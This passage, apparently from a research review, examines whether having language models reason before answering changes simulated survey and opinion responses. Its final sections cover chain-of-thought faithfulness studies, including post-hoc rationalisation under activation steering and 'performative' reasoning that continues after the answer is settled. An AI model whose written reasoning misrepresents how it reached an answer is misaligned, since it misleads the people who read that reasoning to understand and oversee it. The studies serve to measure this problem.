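Nobody has measured *w* in the same way for opinion questions, where a long reply, for example about abortion, might contain a disclaimer and no argument. The correction by 1 − *w* failed on a benchmark of factual questions where many correct answers are long names. But opinion researchers can count *w* easily because it needs no answer key. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) mentions that some models explain themselves unasked in opinion tasks too, while others may not respond unless the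 prompt requests reasons.

Kour and colleagues' direct prompt told models never to explain, but the researchers read the answer from between two tags, so a model could still write something before them. But the prompt also included two worked examples with bare answers, and in Ariel and colleagues' maths test, five such examples cut *w* from 44% to 4%. Spontaneous reasoning is therefore probably a modest problem in Kour and colleagues' results, though they do not report reply lengths.

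With reasoning models, experimenters can vary the hidden chain of thought instead. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, compared low and higher reasoning settings in five models on 100 moral scenarios, such as diverting a runaway trolley. The visible output gave the verdict before the reasons in both settings, so only the hidden reasoning differed. The majority verdict from three answers changed between settings in 1% of scenarios each for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Within a single setting, the three answers disagreed in 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, so the smallest changes are no larger than noise.

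Those percentages are low partly because most of the scenarios were easy. All five models agreed on 79 of them in the low setting, and more reasoning produced only four dissenting verdicts on those scenarios. The models changed about 25 verdicts in total, so about 21 of the changes were on the other 21 scenarios, or one for every five verdicts. Some of this is noise, because a single stray answer in the low setting can make a scenario count as disputed, and asking the model again would often reverse that answer. Even so, a low average over mostly uncontroversial questions is weak evidence about contested ones, which are the usual subject of opinion studies.

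Claude wrote an average of 33 reasoning tokens per answer and Qwen3.5 wrote 2,639, so Claude's answers may have been stable only because it hardly reasoned. Madur's results don't contradict the larger effects in the housing experiment, because that experiment tested smaller models without a reasoning mode and asked for an explicit rationale.

### Why might the answer change?

One possible explanation is that writing about a consideration gives it more weight. A model that has written a paragraph about how close the flats will be then generates its label with that paragraph in its context. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* counted keywords in the explanations and found that they mentioned distance more often when the reasons came first, by 32 percentage points for Qwen, 34 for Phi and 14 for Gemma. Qwen also mentioned affordability 15 points less often and neighbourhoods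 14 points more often, while Phi mentioned uncertainty 27 points more often.

For Qwen this fits the fall in support, since affordability is an obvious argument for the flats and distance may be an argument against them. But the counts compare reasons written before a label with reasons written after one. A model that has already answered "support" will tend to write reasons for supporting, so the different labels could have caused the difference in topics. The researchers also did not test whether the topics a model mentioned explained its switches. Gemma's answers changed most even though its references to distance increased least.

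Sampling the extra text could also affect the label, because each run may produce a different argument, which may then lead to a different label, as with the paragraphs about rents and traffic in the earlier example. Kour and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for the lower reliability. They also suggest that reasoning may bring out conflicts that a direct answer skips over.

Extra randomness can produce a one-sided shift. If a model's direct answers are all at the top of the scale, added variety can only lower them. Gemma's one-way shift rules out ordinary noise between identical formats, but it doesn't prove that the model's reasons consistently favoured opposition. Running the reasoning-first format several times per prompt would test this. If nearly every run gave the same lower answer, variety in the text would not explain the shift.

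In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), asking models to explain their reasoning before making economic choices generally made the choices more deterministic. It also increased position bias, the tendency to pick an option because of where it appears in the list. The estimated bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.38 to 1.52 for Ministral 3 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 9B. When a model's answer changes after it gives reasons, the order of the options may therefore be the cause.

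Asking for reasons may also imply a different task. "Support or oppose?" looks like a survey question, whereas "explain, then answer" could look like an essay question or a demand for a defensible position. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* draws on research on people to make a related distinction between justifying a position one has to defend and merely communicating one's reasons.

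Kour and colleagues give an example of a model reinterpreting its task. Llama 3.3 70B first answered that climate change would affect its life significantly, because of the effects on people. When asked to reconsider, it wrote that it was a digital assistant without a physical presence and chose the option at the opposite end of the scale. It had stopped answering from a human standpoint, but its written view of the climate had not changed. In a persona study, a similar shift would replace the simulated homeowner's opinion with the assistant's.

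Label-first prompts also ask for an explanation, but they barely changed Qwen's or Gemma's answers, so the request alone does not explain the change in those two models. It may explain the change in Phi. Neither study can separate the effect of the reasons' content from the variation introduced by sampling them, because neither gave a model a fixed paragraph and then sampled the label many times. The studies also did not test whether writing an equally long text about something else would have had the same effect.

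### What happens when people write reasons first

Psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether reasons produce people's opinions or merely justify them. In *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*, Blumenau (2024) tested both views on more than 4,000 people in the UK. Each person gave an opinion on four of six issues, including the minimum wage, the top rate of income tax and transgender rights. A randomly chosen half first wrote down as many reasons for their view as they could.

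The political scientist John Zaller's account of opinions predicts that writing reasons first will make answers more stable. He argues that people hold many considerations for and against a policy, and answer by averaging the few that come to mind when asked. If each consideration has variance σ² and a person averages *J* of them, the opinion has variance σ²/J. Someone who thinks of four considerations instead of one would therefore give answers with half the standard deviation. If reasons instead only justify a gut reaction, writing them down should change little, or perhaps make opinions more extreme.

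Blumenau found that giving reasons changed people's reported opinions very little. People who gave reasons were no more consistent between the first survey, in January 2022, and the second, that May and June. The correlation between their answers in the two surveys was only 0.007 higher (95% interval -0.039 to 0.049). Giving reasons hardly changed how much people disagreed with one another, and it did not shift opinion to the left or right on average. In the first sample, it made opinions on different issues slightly more correlated with one another, by 0.086, but in a new sample of 1,438 people the difference was 0.005.

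The participants seem to have made an effort. The typical person in the reasons group spent 69 seconds on an issue before giving an opinion, compared with 6 seconds in the other group. Typical answers were 15 to 22 words long. Blumenau takes the results as evidence against Zaller's sampling account, but notes that reasons could still produce opinions if people think of the same ones every time. Psychologists have found that thinking about reasons changes people's choices in other areas, mostly consumer decisions, so the result may be specific to politics.

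The models that Kour and colleagues tested gave slightly less stable answers after reasoning, which is also not what Zaller predicted. But the two measures of stability are not equivalent, because the models answered the same question five times with no memory of earlier attempts, while people answered months apart and could remember their views.

Blumenau's experiment also could not detect whether individuals changed their answers, because each person answered in only one format. If writing reasons had made 15% of people less supportive of a policy and 14% more supportive, as happened with Phi's answers, the averages could have stayed almost the same. A shift like Gemma's, with a third of all answers moving in the same direction, would very likely have shown in the averages.

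## Does reasoning first bring simulated answers closer to people's answers?

Reasoning first usually makes only a small difference, and whether it helps depends on how closeness is measured. It tends to make models slightly worse at predicting how a particular person voted, but it often helps them reproduce the mix of answers within a group. In the housing experiment, reasoning first lowered some models' support for affordable flats, which is an improvement only if real residents were less supportive too. Researchers need survey data from real people to check this.

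### Predicting one person's answer

Ahnert and colleagues ran the largest test, with 32 million simulated responses. They gave models the profiles of real survey respondents and asked for each person's answer. Three of the four surveys asked about votes in the US presidential election of 2016 (4,270 people) and the German federal elections of 2017 (1,976) and 2025 (6,771). The fourth was a 2021 survey of Americans, from which they used 500 people and seven questions about social and cultural change, answered on a five-point scale. The ten models were versions of Llama, OLMo and Qwen with 1 to 70 billion parameters. That total counts two Qwen models twice, once with reasoning mode off and once with it on.

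Three of the eight methods take the answer from the probabilities of the first answer tokens. In another three, the model gives structured output, either a direct answer, an answer preceded by reasoning, or a percentage for every option. In the other two, the model writes freely and then classifies its own text. The prompt described the model as a political scientist predicting responses, so the reasoning field contained an analyst's forecast rather than a voter's own reasons.

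The score was macro-F1. For each option, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that option that were right with the share of people choosing that option whose choice the model predicted. Macro-F1 averages this over the options, so a small party counts as much as a large one. The table gives the average gain in macro-F1 over the common method of reading the first token's probabilities.

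| Survey | Direct answer | Reasoning-first |
|---|---|---|
| US vote, 2016 | .148 | .138 |
| German vote, 2017 | .242 | .219 |
| German vote, 2025 | .218 | .196 |
| US attitudes, 2021 | .015 | .052 |

Direct answers and reasoning-first answers both beat the common method by a wide margin on votes, and the differences between the two formats are small. Direct answers do better on all three vote surveys, by .010 to .023, and reasoning-first answers do better on attitudes, by .037.

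Switching on reasoning mode in Qwen 3 32B had similarly mixed effects. Averaged over all eight methods, macro-F1 fell by .031 to .058 on the vote surveys and rose by .036 on attitudes. Invalid replies may explain some of the loss on votes, because they count as wrong and reasoning models often produced them under the methods that read token probabilities. Scores on attitudes rose despite this problem.

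Ahnert and colleagues do not explain the exception, but it may be due to the difference between the questions. A profile that names a person's party almost reveals their vote, and a model can use that without writing out any reasoning. Attitudes to social change are harder to infer from a profile. On those attitudes, direct answers did barely better than the weakest methods, which left more room for reasoning to help.

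The scoring method may also contribute. Suppose nine in ten Democrats vote for Clinton and nine in ten Republicans for Trump, and the two groups are equally large. A model that always picks the party's candidate is right 90% of the time. If it picks the other candidate for a random tenth of each group, it is right only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, because most of those randomly chosen voters are not the ones who actually crossed party lines. Macro-F1 also falls from .90 to .82.

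An attitude question might instead have 60% agreeing and 40% disagreeing, with nothing in the profiles to show who does which. Always answering "agree" gives a macro-F1 of .375, because the score for "disagree" is zero. Answering "agree" at random 60% of the time raises it to .50. If reasoning adds variety to the answers, it could therefore lower the score on votes and raise it on attitudes.

But variety can't be the whole explanation. In the second example, the share of correct answers falls from 60% to 52%. In the attitude survey, however, the models got slightly more answers exactly right when they reasoned first than when they answered directly, and their answers followed the real differences between groups of respondents more closely. Reasoning seems to have helped the models connect these profiles to these questions, at least a little.

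### Matching a group

In the voting example, the model that adds exceptions gets more individuals wrong than the model that always picks the party's candidate, but it matches both groups' vote shares exactly. The model without exceptions portrays every Democrat as a Clinton voter. Real surveys include many people who vote against their party. One of the hardest people to predict in the 2016 data was a strong Democrat from California who reported voting for Trump.

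Ahnert and colleagues compared the distribution of answers within groups, such as women or the residents of one state. Reasoning first came closer to the human data than answering directly in three of the four surveys, all except the 2016 US vote. Asking for a percentage for every option, without reasoning, did better than reasoning first in three of the four. A researcher who needs only group distributions could therefore ask for percentages instead, which requires the model to generate less text.

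*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compares models' answers with those of whole countries and recommends having models reason before they answer. The study put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, without assigning them personas. Each run covered the whole questionnaire in one conversation and counted as one respondent. The models gave either a number alone or a step-by-step justification followed by a number.

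The main measure is the squared difference between the model's answers and the national average, with answers scaled from 0 to 1, averaged over the questions. Between Western countries this distance ranges from .009 to .024, and between Germany and Iran it is .069. The first two columns of figures below give the model's distance from US answers, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Model | Sampling | Greedy decoding | Self-correlation distance |
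|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | .041 → .022 | .094 → .188 | 1.17 → 1.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | .073 → .059 | .098 → .088 | 1.26 → 1.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | .074 → .062 | .082 → .199 | 2.13 → 1.25 |
| EuroLLM 9B | .059 → .125 | .165 → .130 | 1.56 → 1.74 |

With repeated sampling, reasoning first brought Mistral's answers as close to the US average as some Western countries' answers are to one another. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, reasoning first doubled Mistral's distance from that average. Libovický therefore recommends reasoning-first prompts with at least 100 samples. With sampling, Llama and Qwen also moved closer, by .014 and .012, but EuroLLM's distance more than doubled, so the recommendation doesn't hold for every model.

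Sampling probably helps partly because an average of many answers can fall between the answer options. On a four-point question, the possible answers are 0, .33, .67 and 1. If the national average is .5, the best single answer is off by .17, a squared distance of .028. That is more than Mistral's average distance with reasoning and sampling. An average over 100 sampled answers can equal .5. With greedy decoding, the result also depends on a single line of reasoning.

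The last column asks whether the answers fit together as people's answers do. People who want religion to play a larger part in society, for example, may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický computes the correlation between every pair of questions, across respondents for the human data and across runs for the model. The self-correlation distance measures how far apart the two resulting tables are. (It is the Frobenius norm of their difference, which is based on the sum of the squared differences between entries.)

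Between countries, this distance ranges from 0.64 to 0.95. Mistral with reasoning and sampling, the setup that best matched the US averages, scored 1.62 because its answers predicted one another too well. Mistral's direct answers were already outside the human range at 1.17, and reasoning moved them further out. For Qwen, reasoning reduced the distance from 2.13 to 1.25.

Asking the questions in a single conversation may have contributed to this. Once the model has written a paragraph in favour of tradition, that paragraph stays in the context for later questions, and the model may keep its answers consistent with it. The same could happen to agents that carry their earlier reasoning from round to round in an opinion-dynamics experiment.

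### Why the two recommendations differ

Ahnert and colleagues found no consistent benefit from reasoning first, while Libovický recommends it. Much of the disagreement arises because Ahnert and colleagues' result is mainly about predicting individuals, while Libovický's is about national averages. When Ahnert and colleagues looked at groups, they also found that reasoning first did better than answering directly in most surveys.

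The use of personas explains another part of the difference between the studies. Without personas, simulated respondents differ only through sampling, so greedy decoding gives them all the same answers. This helps explain why the decoding method mattered so much in Libovický's study. In the study by Ahnert and colleagues, the respondents differed in their profiles, and the decoding method had no clear effect on individual predictions.

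The effect also depends on the model. Reasoning with sampling halved the distance from people's answers for Mistral but doubled it for EuroLLM. A simulated network needs individual agents whose opinions are plausible together, so a good match to the national average is weak support for having those agents reason first.

### Does reasoning narrow the range of answers?

Several researchers suspect that reasoning pushes simulated people towards the same few answers. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 respondents to the World Values Survey on 16 questions about gender, politics and religion. With chain-of-thought prompts, the answers were concentrated on a few options, most strongly for Llama 4. Accuracy was about the same as with direct prompts. For example, GPT-4o-mini got 40% of the gender questions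 and 41% of the politics questions right with both kinds of prompt.

However, both prompts required the label before the reasoning, and the printed examples follow that order. So although the chain-of-thought prompt told the model to reason before choosing, the study can't show that writing reasons first concentrated the answers. Direct prompts also tended to produce a single viewpoint whatever the profile, and the chain-of-thought answers were closer to the human distribution in five of nine combinations of model and topic.

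In the researchers' own method, the model wrote five claims about the question for each attribute in a profile, such as sex or education, and summarised them. It was then given the summaries before answering. The answers became more varied but no more accurate overall. On the gender questions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 40% to 30%. For half of the questions, the claims all leaned the same way regardless of the attribute, so the extra text often added no new perspective.

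*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, though it is about shopping. In 2010, 52 young Koreans said which instant noodles they would buy under 12 promotions, and the data had never been public. Models answered for the same profiles with no reasoning, free reasoning or reasoning in a set structure. Across the promotions, the correlation between the models' answers and people's was .759 with no reasoning, .722 with free reasoning and .692 with structured reasoning. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, rose in the same order, from .264 to .286 and .290.

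Moon and colleagues suggest that writing out the reasoning commits the model to one justification and so narrows the possible answers. That is plausible, but a higher divergence shows only that the simulated answers matched people's answers less well, which could happen without narrowing. Kour and colleagues found slightly less repeatable answers after reasoning, which suggests the opposite. Two of the models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, may also have done hidden reasoning even in the condition without reasoning.

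Longer hidden reasoning has not helped much either. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of human answers, from moral dilemmas to political surveys, and asked models to predict the percentage of a group that chose each option. If P is the human distribution, Q the model's prediction and U an equal share for every option, the score is essentially

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

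Larger models simulated people's answers better, but using more computation at the time of answering did not bring a similar improvement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score of 45 models, 40.80, and its reasoning version scored 39.46. A score of 100 is perfect, and 0 is no better than giving every option an equal share. The score is based on total variation distance (TVD), the share of answers that would have to move from one option to another to make two distributions match.

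Other studies changed several things at once, so they cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, written for Verasight, a company that sells human surveys, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) compared simulated answers with those of 1,500 Americans. They moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5, asked for step-by-step thinking and added each person's voting record and view on tariffs. The match did not reliably improve, and for approval of Donald Trump it got worse. The prompt told the model to report its reasoning "to yourself" and return only the answer, so this was not a test of visible reasons. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.2 in reasoning mode, which did not fix the mismatch between simulated and human clicks.

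### Training a model to reach a person's known answers

These studies mostly used models whose reasoning had not been trained to resemble a particular person's. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss election candidates, six German parties and 21 American survey respondents. They trained each Swiss candidate's model on 48 policy questions and then tested it on 12 new ones.

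The model first learned from example arguments that another model had written for and against each policy. During reinforcement learning, it then wrote several short pieces of reasoning for the same question, each followed by an answer. Each reply received a reward for matching the person's real answer, plus smaller adjustments for format and length. Training made replies with above-average rewards more likely. The prompt didn't describe the person, so everything the model learned about them came from the questions and answers.

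The best results came from Magistral, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters.

| Macro-F1, in % | Swiss candidates | German parties | US respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Known answers in the prompt, no training | 66.2 | 26.2 | 19.2 |
| Training on example arguments only | 67.6 | 51.9 | 39.2 |
| Example arguments, then reinforcement learning | 70.7 | 53.2 | 45.4 |

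The Swiss score looks much better than the others partly because the Swiss data had only two options, "yes" and "no", whereas the other datasets also had "neutral". On the Swiss data, reinforcement learning scored 1.4 to 6.3 points higher than example arguments alone, but it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's US score from 42.8 to 40.7.

The comparison also does not show how much the reasoning itself contributed, because none of the alternatives used the same reinforcement learning without the written reasons. Training on a person's real answers might have produced much of the gain even if the model gave only labels.

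The models recognised neutral answers worst, and the right-leaning Americans in the sample gave more of them. The models also did worse for people on the right, and often for those in the centre. To test whether a left-wing bias in the model explained this, Berdoz and colleagues reversed every Swiss answer and trained again. Candidates on the right became easier to predict and candidates on the left harder, but scores for the reversed right-wing profiles were still lower than the original left-wing scores. Left-wing profiles may be easier to learn from these questionnaires.

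Training a separate model for each person is expensive, so the study covers few people. Some of the written arguments were illogical or contained made-up facts. The reward for correctness depends only on the final answer, so a bad argument that reaches the right label gets the same reward as a good one.

### What can get lost in prose

Written reasons usually leave out most of a profile. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua, 2026) measured how much this omission worsens models' predictions of shoppers' behavior. The study covers purchases, not opinions, but it isolates the effect of the written text unusually well.

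The models predicted, for example, whether a customer would redeem a coupon. In one condition, the researchers read the model's probability of "yes" directly. In the other, they read it the same way after the model had written two to four sentences of reasoning. They scored the predictions by AUC (.5 for guessing), which is the chance that a randomly chosen customer who redeemed the coupon gets a higher probability than one who did not.

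Direct probabilities ranked the customers better in 12 of 13 comparisons, by up to .145. The comparisons share some models and customers, so they are not independent. In a separate test that changed only the order of decision and reasons, the AUC was .736 with the decision first and .649 with the reasons first.

Kraisingkorn and colleagues describe the reasoning as a text bottleneck, meaning that evidence missing from the prose cannot reach the answer. This would be strictly true if the model saw only its own text when it answered. In that case the text *C* could not hold more information about the real outcome *Y* than the prompt *X* it came from:

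I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; X)

But the prompt is still in the context when the model answers, so the loss must come from how much weight the model puts on what it has just written.

The rationales support this reading. The best single predictor of coupon use was how often the customer had redeemed coupons before. In a model trained to write rationales, the rank correlation between this history and the predicted probability fell from .72 to .31 after the model reasoned. Only 17% of its rationales mentioned the history. On a US dataset, a third of its rationales opened with one of three stock phrases, mostly about being careful with money. A different model, trained on that dataset to answer first, still cited the customer's record when it reasoned, and its correlation fell by only .03.

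Some of the loss came from chance variation in how the reasoning was worded, since averaging over three reasoning texts closed 28% of the gap. Empty or neutral text in the thinking block caused almost no loss, so the loss came from the content of the reasoning, not the format.

An opinion study could lose information in the same way. A model asked about the flats might write a sensible paragraph about traffic but give too little weight to the homeowner's votes against every earlier project. But nobody has run this test on opinions, and the largest losses were in models the researchers had trained on shopping data. The model without this training is closer to what most persona studies use. With reasoning, its score for ranking customers rose by 2.2 hundredths on one task and fell by 2.5 and 3.9 hundredths on two others.

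Simulated answers can also be judged by how close their average is to the real rate. In the coupon data, 20% of customers redeemed. One trained model's probabilities averaged 76% when it answered directly and 21% when it reasoned first, but reasoning made its ranking of customers slightly worse (an AUC of .682, against .697). The direct probabilities were therefore slightly better for predicting which customers would redeem, while reasoning gave a much better estimate of the overall share. Asking for a number from 0 to 100 before any verdict did well on both, with an average of 22% and an AUC of .689.

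This also explains why direct probabilities could do well here but badly for Ahnert and colleagues. A model that leans towards "yes" for everyone can still rank people correctly, but taking its most probable option as the answer gets many of them wrong.

### Judgements of emotion and morality

Labelling the emotion or moral values in a text is a related task, because people reasonably disagree about the answer. Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, gave six models worked examples with expert reasoning and found little benefit except in the smallest. They then scrambled the examples so the reasons and labels no longer fitted the texts. The larger models' answers with the original examples were closer to their answers with the scrambled ones than to the human labels. The models' answers mostly reflected what they had learned before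 seeing the examples, yet the researchers judged 90% to 99% of their reasoning with the original examples to be reasonable.

Newer models show a similar pattern on other subjective tasks. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (Dong, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used human judgements from Netflix about whether content was sensitive and whether a response was good. Explicit reasoning lowered a leading commercial model's macro-F1 on three of four tasks, though only by .003 to .016. Mistral 7B improved on all four, by up to .091, while Qwen 2.5 7B improved on two and got worse on two.

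The choice of persona made a much larger difference. Dong and colleagues had the commercial model reason as each of 1,500 characters, and on one task macro-F1 ranged from .416 to .792. A researcher could not count on getting the top score, because finding the best of the 1,500 characters required the human labels.

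## Is the answer settled before the reasons are written?

A model's answer is sometimes settled before it writes its reasons. On easy questions with a known answer, researchers can often predict what the model will answer before it writes any reasons, and deleting the reasons seldom changes the answer. On harder questions, the answer seems to form while the model writes. Nobody has run the full set of tests on opinions, and the closest studies have mixed results.

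Some tests change the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes too. Others look for the answer in the model's internal activations before the reasoning begins.

### Changing the text

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four ways of changing a model's written reasoning, and later studies still build on these methods. The main model tested had 175 billion parameters and answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, writing about four sentences of reasoning for each question.

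In one test, researchers asked a model for its answer after keeping none of its reasoning, then only the first sentence, then the first two, and so on. If the model gives the same answer without the last three sentences, those sentences probably did not produce it. For each task, the researchers plotted the share of answers that stayed the same against the share of the reasoning kept, and measured the area over the curve (AOC). An AOC of 0 means cutting the reasoning never changed an answer.

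In another test, a second model wrote a mistake into one sentence of the first model's reasoning, and the first model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. When the mistake changed 24% to 20%, the first model arrived at 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

The table gives the results for five of the eight tasks.

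| Task | Accuracy without → with reasoning | AOC, text cut short | AOC, mistake inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% → 43% | .44 | .52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% → 43% | .26 | .31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% → 71% | .12 | .21 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% → 84% | .07 | .15 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% → 96% | .02 | .07 |

Reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers in algebra and fewer than 10% in school science. On LogiQA, the most interesting case for opinion research, reasoning changed many answers but hardly improved the model's accuracy, so reasoning can influence an answer without improving it.

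A model that keeps its answer when its reasoning is cut short may still have relied on that reasoning. The first sentence may have been enough to settle the answer, or the text may contain two arguments that would each have been enough. Only removing all the reasoning tests whether the model needed any, and even then the model has to answer at a point where it would normally have kept writing. In the test that inserts a mistake, a model that notices and corrects the error will also keep its answer, although it has clearly used the text.

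Changed answers can mislead too. The model wrote a new continuation after each inserted mistake, and a new continuation can end in a different answer even without a mistake. This is a bigger problem for opinions, which vary more between runs. With opinions, there is also usually no mistake to insert. A researcher could insert an opposing argument about the flats, but if the model followed it, that would show only that text can change the answer, not that the model's own reasons had produced the original one.

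The other two tests were designed to examine why reasoning raises accuracy. If the exact wording carries hidden information that helps the model, paraphrasing the text should remove the benefit. Lanham and colleagues had another model paraphrase the beginning of the reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same. But average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers switch in both directions, as Phi's answers did in the housing experiment. With opinions, a paraphrase may also weaken an argument by softening its tone.

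The last test replaces the reasoning with filler dots, up to the length of the longest reasoning text. If the model only needed more computation before answering, dots should help as much as sentences. They did not help, and on two tasks they slightly lowered accuracy, perhaps because models rarely see such text in training. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a single "..." instead, citing evidence that repeated filler gives less reliable measurements. But a single "..." does not match the length of the original text, so it tests only whether the model needs the text. Opinion researchers who want to separate the content of the reasons from the effect of writing at length would still need longer filler.

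Lanham and colleagues did not treat any of these tests as proof of faithfulness, because they could not independently verify how the model reached its answers.

Later work measures confidence as well as the final answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step at a time, removed everything after it, and computed

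NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|

LD is the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer in the model's internal scores, so an NLDD of 50 means the corruption halved the lead. On a set of logic puzzles, the average NLDD was 84.3 for Llama 3.1 8B and 20.6 for a DeepSeek model. For Gemma 2 9B it was -52.5, although Gemma got 99% of the puzzles right. A score of -52.5 means the lead grew by half when the reasoning was corrupted, so the reasoning affected the model's confidence, but in the wrong direction. The researchers take the score to mean that Gemma's answer didn't depend on its reasoning, but an answer that ignored the reasoning would give a score near 0.

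### Reading the answer before the first word

None of these tests shows what the model had computed before it began to write. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the coming answer in the activations at the last token of the prompt, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They used five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of yes-or-no question. Their method works like this:

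1. Give the model 500 training questions. For each one, record the activations at the colon, which form a long list of numbers (a vector) at each layer of the model.
2. Let the model write its reasoning and answer, and sort the questions by whether the final answer was "yes" or "no".
3. Average the vectors in each group and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction that points from "no" towards "yes": w = μ_yes − μ_no
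4. Give the model a new question and compare its vector *x* with that direction, using the cosine of the angle between them: s = (x · w) / (|x| |w|)

A higher score *s* predicts "yes". Suppose each vector had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 1) for "no". Then w = (2, 0). A new question with the vector (2.5, 1) scores 0.93 and one with (0.5, 1) scores 0.45, so the probe ranks the first as more likely to end in "yes". The researchers shuffled which answer was option A, so the probe could not succeed by detecting a preference for a letter.

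They measured success by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For each model and task, they also took 50 questions the model had answered correctly and replaced the reasoning with "..." or with a version edited to imply the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed by deleting the reasoning | Answers changed by opposite reasoning |
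|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | .988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Is this behaviour acceptable? | .993–.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Is this sports sentence plausible? | .808–.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | .688–.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%. This fits with the model working out such answers while writing. But deleting the reasoning rarely changed the correct answers to these puzzles either, so the two measures do not entirely agree. The probe's AUC may be low only because a single direction is too simple to capture the answer.

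### Pushing the activations

To check whether the models used this information, Cox and colleagues tried steering, which means changing the activations while the model writes. At every token after the prompt, they added a multiple of the direction *w*:

x̃ = x + αw

A positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". Steering often reversed correct answers, and did so more often than an equally strong push in a random direction at right angles to *w*. In one case, the model normally gave a true premise about Lionel Messi and answered correctly, but when steered, it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and based its wrong answer on that.

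This looks like post-hoc rationalisation, with false premises that fit a conclusion imposed from outside, but it was not the most common result. A language model classified the reasoning behind the reversed answers, and the researchers had it recheck a random sample of 200. In its original labels for that sample, 108 answers had false premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them, 47 had false premises that supported the conclusion, and 40 had true premises that did not support it. Strong steering seems to have damaged the reasoning in many cases as well as redirecting it.

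The researchers also steered the tokens of the final answer, so some of the reversals may have come from changing the answer directly. Those reversals would be weak evidence of any earlier decision. Testing this would require stopping the steering before the answer begins.

These models were not reasoning models. When Cox and colleagues repeated the work on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, the probe did much worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering reversed barely more answers than a random push did. Other reasoning models have been easier to steer on a different kind of choice. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model would call an external tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. Steering changed that choice in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified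 the new choice.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed the answer through the whole chain of thought in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used general exam questions from MMLU-Redux, many of which mainly require recall, and graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. At many points in each text, they tried to get the model's final answer in three ways:

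- A probe read the activations of all the tokens so far, with learned weights for how much each token counted.
- A forced answer made the model stop and choose an option at once.
- A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer it indicated, or "N/A" if it indicated none.

On the exam questions, the probe and the forced answers were already accurate at the start, long before the reader could tell which answer was coming. On the science questions, all three started near chance and improved together. The researchers compared how fast the reader's accuracy rose through the text with how fast it rose for the probe and for the forced answers. A gap near 0 between the rates means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model reached it.

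| Model and questions | Gap, probe and reader | Gap, forced answer and reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, exam questions | .417 | .505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, science questions | .012 | .010 |
| GPT-OSS, exam questions | .435 | .334 |
| GPT-OSS, science questions | .227 | .185 |

The contrast is very clear for DeepSeek-R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS. On the exam questions, the probe could generally detect the answer earlier in larger DeepSeek models. Similarly, Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answers after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did on seven of eight tasks.

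Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident but keeps writing as if it were still deciding. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was over 90% confident from the start about the meaning of "New World Order", yet it went through all four options three times. Some of the reader's delay may reflect this style of writing, since the reader can't report an answer until the end if the text reviews every option before choosing one. The style still misleads anyone who takes the text as a record of a decision in progress.

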